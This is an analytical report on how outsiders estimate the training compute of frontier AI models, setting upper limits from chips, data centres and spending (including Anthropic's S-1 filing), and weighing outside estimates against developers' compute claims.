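Estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, depend on the evidence used. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models gives a figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI started from the training cluster because it had more evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of FLOP. It estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days (10th to 90th percentiles).

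At 40% utilisation, the smaller cluster running for the shorter time would perform 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the larger one running for the longer time would perform 5.6 × 10^26. Both are well above the 6.4 × 10^25 estimated from test scores. To match that estimate, utilisation would have to be as low as 21% even for the smaller cluster and shorter run.

OpenAI staff have also compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4. A page of technical notes, *GPT 4.5*, records OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, saying that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, so the company had to spread the training over several while "aiming for another 10x jump". Ten times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 would be 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, in the middle of the range estimated from the hardware. However, Tootoonchian described an aim, and the tenfold jump may have referred to something other than FLOP.

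Another newsletter post, *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, takes the tenfold increase as given. It fits a trend to the eight text-only models in Meta's 2024 Llama 3 series and finds that GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the trend predicts for that much extra compute, or better. Epoch AI's lower estimate also relies on test scores, but uses different reference models and assumptions, so a threefold difference between the two is not surprising. The hardware evidence and Tootoonchian's remark make a total above 10^26 FLOP more likely than 6.4 × 10^25.

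The best available estimate of GPT-5's training compute is only a comparison with its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was probably the first model in the series to take less training compute than the one before it. Earlier generations had each used roughly 100 times as much as the last. Transformer, an AI news site, estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining compute to continue that trend.

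Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI got better results from post-training. The new methods behind reasoning models let developers cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could reduce pretraining from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments, and its competitors were catching up.

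The argument is plausible, but Epoch AI gives no total for GPT-5 and says the exact numbers are uncertain. The argument also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A smaller final run would therefore have been weak evidence that OpenAI was slowing down.

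xAI's remarks about its hardware make its models easier to estimate. Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, was the first model in Epoch AI's database above 10^26. If xAI's claim of a tenfold increase referred to its own Grok 2, which Epoch AI puts at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, Grok 3 would have taken 3.0 × 10^26.

Epoch AI scaled up what it knew about Grok 3 to estimate that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100 chip-hours. It cautioned that the estimate is quite uncertain because xAI's public statements are "often vague". It put Grok 4's total compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The two estimates imply a utilisation of 57% at the H100's 16-bit peak speed, which is higher than the usual 30 to 50%. At 40% utilisation, the same chip-hours would give 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The high utilisation could be explained by some 8-bit arithmetic or by an error in either estimate.

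Epoch AI also estimated that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. It calculated both figures from the chip-hours, so they aren't independent evidence for the total.

The table brings these estimates together. The second and third figures for GPT-4.5 are calculations from the evidence above.

| Model | Main evidence | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
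| GPT-4 | Leaked hardware and duration | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | Test scores | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | Cluster and duration | 1.2–5.6 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | "10x jump" from GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | Comparison with GPT-4.5 | Less than GPT-4.5 |
| Grok 3 | Hardware, duration and xAI's statements | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | Scaled up from Grok 3 | 5 × 10^26 |

### What the confidence grades mean

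Epoch AI's three confidence grades depend on how much its researchers had to assume.

| Grade | 90% range | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 either way | The developer reported everything, or the researchers had to assume only something with a narrow range, such as utilisation |
| Likely | A factor of 10 either way | More of the details are ambiguous, such as the number precision for MedBERT |
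| Speculative | A factor of about 31 either way | The estimate relies almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported details, such as hardware and training time |

Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative entry. Taken literally, that grade puts GPT-4's training compute between 7 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The low end is only about twice GPT-3's total, which is hard to believe given how much better GPT-4 performs. The range is so wide because Epoch AI assigns every entry one of three grades and does not calculate a separate range for each model. A tighter range has to come from the underlying evidence. The leaked details of GPT-4's chips and training time imply 1.9 to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, though that estimate is only as reliable as the leak.

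The grades also differ between Epoch AI's publications. In its mid-2025 list, Epoch AI labels estimates high-precision, low-precision or speculative, and it labels the GPT-4 estimate low-precision. Speculative estimates can involve a long chain of guesses. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI began with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thought had probably taken 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Opus 4 was larger and newer, so it had almost certainly taken more, and might have been on the same scale as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Epoch AI estimated a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 and listed 1.5 × 10^26. Any error in the Sonnet figure, which came from test scores, would carry through to the Opus 4 estimate.

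If the grades are accurate, about one in ten actual totals should fall outside its range. Outsiders can't check this for closed models, because developers rarely publish the actual total later. DeepSeek's late disclosure for R1 was an exception, and it suggested that Epoch AI's estimate had been too high.

### Why estimates are running out

By August 2026, most leading closed models had no public training-compute estimate. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 AI systems to see whether public data could support forecasts of AI progress. Its compute figures came mainly from Epoch AI and Our World in Data.

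| Type of system | In the audit | With a compute figure | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 19 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 |

The 19 included every closed 2026 model in the audit. Costa chose systems that were historically important or useful for studying compute and capability, so 19 out of 27 is not the rate for all closed models. The contrast is still striking, especially as some of the eight closed systems with a figure have only a rough estimate.

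The gaps make it hard to study whether compute still drives progress. Costa wanted to compare training compute with results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. Only seven of the 62 systems had both figures. None of the open-weight systems had a METR result, and most of the closed ones lacked a compute figure. Costa warns against treating the missing values as random, because they depend on a model's age and on whether it is open. A trend based only on the models with both figures could therefore be misleading.

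The shortage is partly due to secrecy, which was already a problem in 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted 70 notable new models from that year but had compute figures for only 44. Epoch AI was still able to estimate training compute for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, despite developers' secrecy about both, but the methods it used have since become less reliable.

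Of the evidence used to estimate training compute, test scores have lost the most reliability. Reasoning training can raise a model's scores a great deal with little extra compute, and reasoning models also use more compute on each answer. Epoch AI therefore does not use benchmarks to estimate training compute for reasoning models such as o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since applied similar training to most leading models.

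To fit a curve, Epoch AI also needs recent models with known compute, and these are now mostly open-weight models with fairly small training runs. Qwen3 took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, and Kimi K2's published parameters and tokens give about 3 × 10^24. Using these to estimate the compute of a model that took 10^26 FLOP would mean extrapolating by a factor of 20 to 30. Llama 3.1 405B used closer to that much compute, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but Meta released it in 2024 and newer models are more efficient.

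Reports of hardware have become harder to interpret as post-training has grown. Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate many attempts at a task, and chips run less efficiently when generating text than in pretraining. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining on H800s. For reinforcement learning, it assumes 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix, which shows how uncertain the figure is. A million H800-hours would give 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP at 35% utilisation but only 1.8 × 10^23 at 5%. An outsider who knows the chips and the duration, but not how the developer divided the time between stages, could be wrong by a factor of seven.

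Estimates for 2026 models are mostly guesses. Some commentators have suggested totals above 10^27 FLOP for the largest models, but they based these on the chips they thought a developer would use, not on reports of an actual run. According to McCandlish's statement, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below 10^26 FLOP, though it doesn't rule out larger exceptions. These figures differ by more than a factor of ten, but they may not refer to the same models.

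Epoch AI's forecasts have become hard to test for the same reason. In May 2025, it projected that about 30 notable models would have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. There are no longer enough public estimates to count them. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. By November 2026, it was testing GPT-6.2 Astra on real work tasks, but the recent publications listed on its *Our latest work* page include no compute total for that or any other new model. They mostly cover chip sales, data centres and company spending on compute, which outsiders can still observe.

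## Setting an upper limit from chips, data centres and spending

Outsiders who can't estimate how much compute a training run took can still estimate the most it could have taken. A developer can't train on more chips than it has, or for longer than the time between starting a model and releasing it. Multiplying these limits gives a resource ceiling. The method doesn't need test scores or leaks about a particular model, so it works even for the 2026 models whose training compute nobody has been able to estimate.

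### Calculating a ceiling

The calculation is the hardware formula with the largest plausible inputs instead of the most likely ones:

ceiling = chips available × largest share for one run × longest run × peak speed × highest utilisation

Developers use several makes of chip, so researchers count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total speed.

Suppose a developer can put 500,000 H100-equivalents on one run for 100 days at 35% utilisation. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, and the H100's 16-bit peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s, so the limit is:

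500,000 × (8.64 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.35 ≈ 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP

That is about three times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

A 100-day run at 35% utilisation is typical, but some runs last longer or achieve higher utilisation. Epoch AI thought GPT-4.5 might have trained for as long as 165 days, and utilisation can reach 50%. With those inputs, the same chips could perform 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Using 8-bit arithmetic could increase that by up to a factor of two. A claim that exceeds the total calculated from typical inputs is surprising but could still be true, so anyone accusing a developer of exaggerating should use the higher inputs.

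### How many chips each developer has

The number of chips is the hardest input to find. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates it for five developers, covering all the compute each had for research, training and serving customers. The table gives the estimates for December 2025 and how much computation each developer's chips could perform in 100 days at 35% utilisation. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX has acquired.

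| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures | 5.2 × 10^27 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share | 4.7 × 10^27 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power | 3.6 × 10^27 |
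| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share | 3.0 × 10^27 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements and satellite images | 1.8 × 10^27 |

The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) depends on what each company has revealed. OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into numbers of chips using Nvidia's sales of each chip model and the power each one needs. The main doubt is whether OpenAI's figures include cooling and other overheads. If they do, the 2025 total could be little more than a million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI gives this only a 10% chance.

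OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At typical rental prices, that implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the estimate from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. It starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Because OpenAI was describing a competitor, Epoch AI treats the figure as possibly biased and allows for a larger error. About half of that power probably went to Trainium2, an Amazon chip that delivers less computing per watt than Anthropic's other chips. The memo is also hard to reconcile with reported spending. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025 but supposedly had about three-quarters as much power. It may have added most of its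 capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips.

Google and Meta are hard to estimate because it is unclear how each company divides its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents and had 3.4 million running, but that DeepMind's share could have been anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Meta uses many of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements. The estimate of how many went to its AI lab relies partly on offhand remarks in a podcast, and Epoch AI calls it "pretty rough". For SpaceXAI, the documentation gives 635,000 H100-equivalents and the announcement gives 615,000, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about the other developers.

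These estimates are already out of date for models trained in 2026. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. An Amazon campus that Anthropic uses in Indiana also grew by about 200,000 H100-equivalents in the first half of the year. Adding these amounts to the December estimate gives almost 1.7 million, without counting Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would mean roughly four times as much computing capacity as a year earlier. The upper limit for a training run therefore depends on its date, and is much higher for late 2026 than for 2025.

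### What data centres add

Data centres are hard to hide, and outsiders can study them through satellite images, building permits and power supplies. Satellite images are especially useful for dating an expansion. SpaceX disclosed that Colossus 1 and 2 had a combined capacity of 1 gigawatt on 31 March 2026, but gave no figure for the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that Colossus 2 had only its first 110,000 chips in January, so it assumed that the second 110,000 had probably not been running in December.

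The Indiana campus, part of an Amazon project called Rainier, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent in computing power to 470,000 H100s. At 35% utilisation, it could have performed about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, close to the limit in the first illustration. The Indiana figure is a ceiling for only one site, and Anthropic also rents chips elsewhere. A developer can also spread a training run over several data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

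Finding a data centre therefore shows only the minimum number of chips a developer has. To set an upper limit, outsiders would need a complete list of sites, and any undeclared facility would be missing from it. They would also need to know who uses each site, which can change while the buildings stay the same. When Anthropic took over Colossus 1, Anthropic's upper limit rose and the previous user's fell.

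Suppliers' chip totals can provide an upper limit on a developer's compute. Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, equivalent to about 920,000 H100s. Anthropic could not have had more Trainium2 capacity than that. Similar limits on its Nvidia and Google chips would be much looser, because those chips have many more users.

### Anthropic's share registration filing

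Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before a planned public share sale. The filing includes the company's spending on compute, which outsiders had known only from press reports and rivals' estimates.

| Period | Compute and infrastructure expense |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.3 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 alone | $5.6 billion |
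| Third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the half-year figures, and Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives the second-quarter figure. The third-quarter figure is from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI.

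Most of the $8.9 billion went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. This is consistent with Kahn (2026), who reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that cost of revenue for the same six months was $2.4 billion, which would be 27% of the total. That leaves roughly $6 billion or more for research, including experiments as well as finished models.

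A registration filing is stronger evidence than a blog post because a false statement in it creates more legal risk for more people. Anthropic filed under the Securities Act of 1933, which lets investors sue a company over a materially false statement in its registration statement without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. The directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable, so they have good reason to check the figures first. Nobody outside a company has to check its blog posts, and investors suing over one would generally have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it.

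The protection applies only to the filing as it stands when the registration takes effect, and the registration had not taken effect when Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. Companies' half-year figures are also usually unaudited, and Anthropic notes on the cover page that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate.

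The company also isn't liable for other people's summaries of its filing. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research, more than its entire compute expense for the period. The $9.7 billion probably covers all research and development costs, including salaries. Someone setting a ceiling should therefore check figures from summaries against the filing.

### Why dollars convert poorly into FLOP

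Even an exact spending figure gives only a rough idea of compute, because the price of a chip-hour varies widely. Epoch AI cites a 2025 survey that implies a price of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent hour under a long contract. Epoch thinks Google may pay less than $1 on its own chips, because Google avoids a cloud company's profit margin. But Google has also agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for chips equal to about 280,000 H100s, or about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour.

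Outsiders don't know the average price Anthropic pays for compute. The company pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and an unknown part of Colossus 2. It also uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, at prices that may be very different.

If Anthropic spent $6 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026 at $1.50 an hour, it bought 4 billion chip-hours. At 35% utilisation, those would give about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. At $4.50 an hour, the same money would buy only 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP. The real range is wider still, because "compute and infrastructure" may include costs other than chips, such as storage and networking.

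Future spending commitments are even less useful for setting a ceiling. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that by November Anthropic expected to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. Most of that money is for infrastructure, but it will pay for chips that Anthropic could not have used to train its 2026 models. Dividing the commitments by today's rental price would give a huge number of FLOP unrelated to any existing model.

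### A ceiling for Anthropic

For Anthropic, the estimate of its chips is a better starting point than its spending because it doesn't require guessing a price. The table repeats the first illustration with Anthropic's figures for December 2025.

| Input | Illustration | Anthropic, typical inputs | Anthropic, generous inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 1.19 million | 1.72 million |
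| Share for one run | All | Two-thirds | All |
| Length of run | 100 days | 100 days | 165 days |
| Utilisation | 35% | 35% | 50% |
| Result | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP |

The two-thirds share comes from the filing and assumes that Anthropic divides its chips roughly as it divides its spending. Anthropic also publishes how it allocates its compute, which could replace this assumption. Either way, a developer would not normally put all its research compute into one run, since it also has to run experiments and train other models. The generous column goes further and assumes that Anthropic stopped serving customers for five and a half months, which did not happen.

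The two results for Anthropic differ by a factor of five, but each is valid for a different purpose. The lower one is a reasonable guess at the largest run Anthropic could have managed with the chips it had in December 2025. If its models took more compute than that, Anthropic most likely had more chips than Epoch AI thinks. Only the higher one can safely be used to show that a claim is false, and it would need to be doubled if Anthropic used 8-bit arithmetic throughout.

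### Overstatement and understatement

An upper limit can show that a claimed figure is too high. If Anthropic said it had trained a model with 5 × 10^28 FLOP on the chips it had in December 2025, the claim would be false even assuming generous inputs and 8-bit arithmetic. That is also slightly more than all the AI chips in the world could have performed in 100 days at 35% utilisation, based on the estimate in Epoch AI's May newsletter that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the time.

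A claim that is too low is much harder to detect. McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size needs about 33,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days at 35% utilisation, which is less than 3% of what Anthropic had in December 2025. A run ten times larger would need about 334,000, still less than half of the two-thirds assumed to be used for research. Anthropic could therefore report 10^26 FLOP for a model that took 10^27, and the estimate of its chips would not reveal the difference. Spending would not reveal it either. 10^26 FLOP is only 2 to 6% of the research compute that $6 billion might have bought in six months, so a run ten times larger would also fit within that budget.

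None of this is evidence that McCandlish's figure is wrong. A company that has a large fleet of chips, trains several models and runs many experiments would report training totals well below its upper limit even if it reported every total honestly.

A developer has less room to understate its training compute when it puts most of its chips into one model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had about 203,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, when it was developing Grok 3. With all of them running at 35% utilisation, xAI would have needed 76 days to reach the 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for the model, and 152 days to reach twice that. But the first half of Colossus 1 opened only in September 2024, the second half was still coming online at the end of the year, and xAI announced Grok 3 in February 2025. If xAI had reported 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have struggled to hide a run twice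 that size, unless it made heavy use of 8-bit arithmetic. These figures don't confirm Epoch AI's estimate, but they limit how far the true total could be above it.

A ceiling is therefore least useful to a rival when it matters most, when a large developer says it is limiting its training runs. The ceiling can also rise while the developer keeps its word. If Anthropic froze the size of its training runs but kept renting chips to serve more customers, its ceiling would rise with every new data centre. A rival would have to find out what the extra chips were used for, which it cannot learn from their number, power supply or cost.

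## Judging whether an estimate confirms or refutes a claim

A resource ceiling rarely exposes a claim that is too low, so a reader who doubts one usually has to compare it with an outside estimate. The comparison takes four steps:

1. Check that the claim and the estimate cover the same model and the same computation.
2. Ask whether the estimate depends on information from the developer.
3. Compare the gap between the two figures with the estimate's likely error.
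4. Decide whether the estimate confirms the claim, refutes it or leaves the question undecided.

### Scope and independence

Some estimates and claims seem to contradict each other only because they cover different models. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, while McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26. Both can be right, because Anthropic released Opus 4 in 2025. If the two figures cover the same model but different stages of training, the reader can adjust one of them, for example by subtracting post-training compute from the estimate. If the size of that adjustment is a guess, the estimate's error range should be wider.

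A useful test of independence is whether the estimate would have come out differently if the claim were false. Epoch AI's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fails this test because it is based on Anthropic's remarks about cost. If Anthropic had understated the cost, the estimate would be too low by the same proportion and would agree with an understated compute total. The estimates for Grok 2 and Grok 3 are only partly independent because they combine evidence about hardware with statements by xAI and Musk.

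Suppliers can provide more independent evidence, but it is often vague. Nvidia told investors in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting chips from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this very likely means OpenAI. Epoch estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from OpenAI's own power figures, and the result would be about 13% of all the computing power Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia's remark is consistent with that share, but it would also be consistent with 8% or 20%. Rivals are another source, though they have reasons to skew the numbers, as OpenAI may have done in its memo about Anthropic's power.

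### A worked example

Suppose a developer trained last year's model with 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so the trend implies 5 × 10^26 FLOP for this year's model. The developer says it used only 10^26 FLOP again. In fact it used 5 × 10^26, and an outside estimate gives exactly that figure. How strongly does the estimate count against the developer's claim?

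Errors in compute estimates work by multiplication, so an estimate is about as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. On a logarithmic scale these two errors are the same size, and it is reasonable to treat them as following a normal distribution, or bell curve. In a normal distribution, 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. The calculation is then:

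gap = log10(5) = 0.699

standard deviation = log10(range factor) ÷ 1.645

odds = e^(½ × (gap ÷ standard deviation)²)

The last line divides the height of the bell curve at its centre by its height one gap away from the centre. The resulting ratio is how many times more likely an estimate of 5 × 10^26 would be if that were the true total than if the developer's claim were true. With a 90% range of a factor of 3 in either direction, the standard deviation is 0.477 ÷ 1.645 = 0.290. The gap is then 2.41 standard deviations, and the ratio is e^2.90, or about 18 to 1.

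The table repeats this for the ranges behind Epoch AI's three confidence grades. The last two columns give the probability that the claim is true for a reader who first thought it 50% or 90% likely and considers only these two totals.

| 90% range | Gap in standard deviations | Odds against the claim | Claim true, starting from 50% | Claim true, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 3 | 2.41 | 18 to 1 | 5% | 33% |
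| A factor of 10 | 1.15 | 1.9 to 1 | 34% | 82% |
| A factor of 31 | 0.77 | 1.3 to 1 | 43% | 87% |

If a reader considers a claim refuted once its chance of being true falls to about 5%, only the best estimate refutes it, and only for a reader who began with no opinion. The other cases remain undecided, even though the developer understated its compute fivefold and the estimate was exactly right. An estimate with a factor-of-10 range would reach 18 to 1 against the claim only if the developer had understated its total about 29-fold.

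An estimate can miss the true value by enough to fall closer to the false claim, which favours the developer. The chance of this is 11% when the estimate's range is a factor of 3, and 28% when it is a factor of 10.

The growth rate is also uncertain, and Epoch AI gives a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. If the developer had followed the true trend, the best estimate would give odds of 9 to 1 if that trend were fourfold and 37 to 1 if it were sixfold. The recent part of the trend is the least well measured, because few closed models from 2026 have a compute estimate. If other developers have also slowed, a model trained with one fifth of the compute predicted by the old trend is not evidence of unusual restraint.

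The same calculation shows the limits of what an estimate can confirm. Suppose instead that the developer is honest and the estimate matches its claim of 10^26, with a range of a factor of 3. The estimate favours the claim over 5 × 10^26 by 18 to 1, but over 2 × 10^26 by only 1.7 to 1. It therefore confirms that the developer did not follow the trend, but not that the stated figure is accurate.

Legal thresholds need a slightly different test. A 90% range leaves a 5% chance on each side, so a reader can be 95% confident that a model crossed a threshold only if the whole range lies above it. For the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the estimate must be at least 3 × 10^25 if the range extends a factor of 3 in each direction, or 10^26 if it extends a factor of 10. Epoch AI believed that 33 models had reached 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and it could not confidently rule out another 22 that it thought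 were below the threshold.

### How accurate past estimates have been

These odds depend on the ranges being right. If an estimate's real 90% range were a factor of 5 instead of 3, the odds in the example would fall from 18 to 1 to about 4 to 1. The best way to test the ranges is to compare old estimates with official figures that developers published later, but only one clear case exists.

Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's R1 cost $1 million, 3.4 times the $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported. Epoch AI had calculated about $1 million for the R1-Zero stage alone, but kept that figure for all the stages together because it was unsure of its inputs. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the R1 paper in *Nature*, gives $202,000 for R1-Zero, so Epoch AI's calculation for that stage was too high by a factor of about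 five.

The error in FLOP may have been much larger. Epoch AI assumed that R1-Zero produced about 65,000 answers for each training step. DeepSeek's supplement gives 512 answers per step for a smaller test version with 32 billion parameters. If DeepSeek used the same number for R1-Zero, Epoch AI's figure of 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP was more than a hundred times too high, and the chips ran at only about 1% of their 16-bit peak speed. The cost estimate would have been closer because Epoch AI also assumed much higher utilisation, partly offsetting the error in FLOP.

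None of this changes R1's total much, because V3's pretraining accounts for most of it. Adding Epoch AI's figure for R1-Zero to V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP gives 3.9 × 10^24, which is at most 18% too high. The case therefore casts more doubt on estimates of reinforcement learning, a growing part of training, than on estimates of whole models.

Two other cases are weaker tests:

- Amodei's remark about the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate from test scores, but a nearly identical remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed a ninefold range.
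- Inflection's statement that Inflection-2.5 took 40% of GPT-4's compute implies at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, about a fifth more than Epoch AI's estimate, if Inflection-2.5 took at least as much as Inflection-2. However, Inflection may have got its figure for GPT-4 from the same leak as everyone else.

Epoch AI's tests on models with known compute are the best substitute for later disclosures. Its estimates from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and about 5% were off by more than a factor of five, the size of the gap in the worked example. An estimate with that accuracy would give odds of about 4 to 1 or 7 to 1 against the false claim, depending on whether the calculation uses the average error or the range. Five of the seven results Epoch AI lists individually were too high, as was its estimate for R1. These are too few results to establish a general bias, but an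 upward bias would make an honest developer's low total look false.

The accuracy of the ranges themselves is therefore poorly tested. Even ten later disclosures would not settle whether Epoch AI's 90% ranges are accurate, because if they contained the true value only 70% of the time, there would still be a 15% chance that at least nine of the ten values fell inside. Future disclosures may also provide less evidence, because the closed 2026 models in Costa's audit have no outside estimates to compare with a published total.

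### Comparing successive models

A claim of restraint is often about growth in compute from one model to the next, so a reader may not need either model's exact total. If an analyst assumes too high a utilisation rate for one model, the same mistake probably affects the next, and dividing one estimate by the other removes it. Denain and Wu treat such errors as shared across models in their study of spending on training. Each run of their simulation applies one utilisation rate and one chip price to every model, because they regard both as largely conditions of the market or period.

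How much this helps depends on how much error the two estimates share. Suppose each has a 90% range of a factor of 10. The developer claims its compute did not grow, but it grew fivefold, and the estimates correctly show this.

| Share of error variance in common | 90% range for growth | Odds against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | A factor of 26 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Half | A factor of 10 | 1.9 to 1 |
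| Nine-tenths | A factor of 2.8 | 27 to 1 |

A comparison of two estimates is less reliable than a single estimate if the two share less than half their error variance. If they share nearly all of it, comparing two poor estimates can give better evidence than one good estimate.

Compute estimates for successive models from one developer share the most error when an analyst can use the same method for both and the models were trained on the same type of chip, with a similar mix of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Recent models often don't meet these conditions. For example, GPT-5 relied more on post-training than GPT-4.5, so an error in the estimate for one would not necessarily apply to the other.

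Test scores are especially unsuitable for this comparison because a developer's methods improve between models. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Barnett cites, a developer that kept its compute constant for a year would appear to have tripled it, and anyone relying on the scores would mistake better engineering for a broken promise.

Some estimates also can't be compared because one is derived from the other, as Grok 4's is from Grok 3's. Their ratio mostly reflects the analyst's assumption about growth. A growth rate also can't reveal whether a developer misreports its compute by the same factor every year. If it always reported half its true compute, its reported growth would still be correct.

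### Incentives to misreport

Developers can have reasons to underreport compute. A low total makes a developer look restrained to governments, rivals and the public, and it may keep a model under a legal threshold. It can also impress investors, who may take it as a sign of good engineering. CTV News attributes the fall in technology shares after DeepSeek's releases of January 2025 to investors' fears for leaders such as Nvidia. The fall shows how much a low figure can matter commercially, though it doesn't suggest that DeepSeek's figures were false.

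Developers also have reasons to report a high total. Investors and customers may see a very large training run as evidence that a developer is among the leaders, and a rival may decide that it cannot afford to compete. The same company can face pressure in both directions, because regulators and investors both read the figure. It may respond by choosing the most convenient of several defensible ways to define what the total covers, without stating anything false.

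A reader should use the developer's incentives to set the starting probability in the table above. A claim that serves the developer's interests might start at 50%, and one that harms those interests at 90%. Adjusting the estimate for incentives as well would give them too much weight.

Incentives matter most near a threshold, where a small change in the total has large legal consequences. If a developer reported 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP and the true figure were 1.2 × 10^25, even an outside estimate equal to the true figure, with a factor-of-3 range, would give odds of only 1.06 to 1 against the report. Outside estimates are practically useless for a difference that small, and only someone with access to the developer's records could settle it.

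### What a low total would prove about restraint

If the evidence confirms a low total, it shows that the developer used little compute on that model, within the stated scope. A rival would still want to know whether the developer had slowed its progress, because a developer can make progress in several ways without a larger final run.

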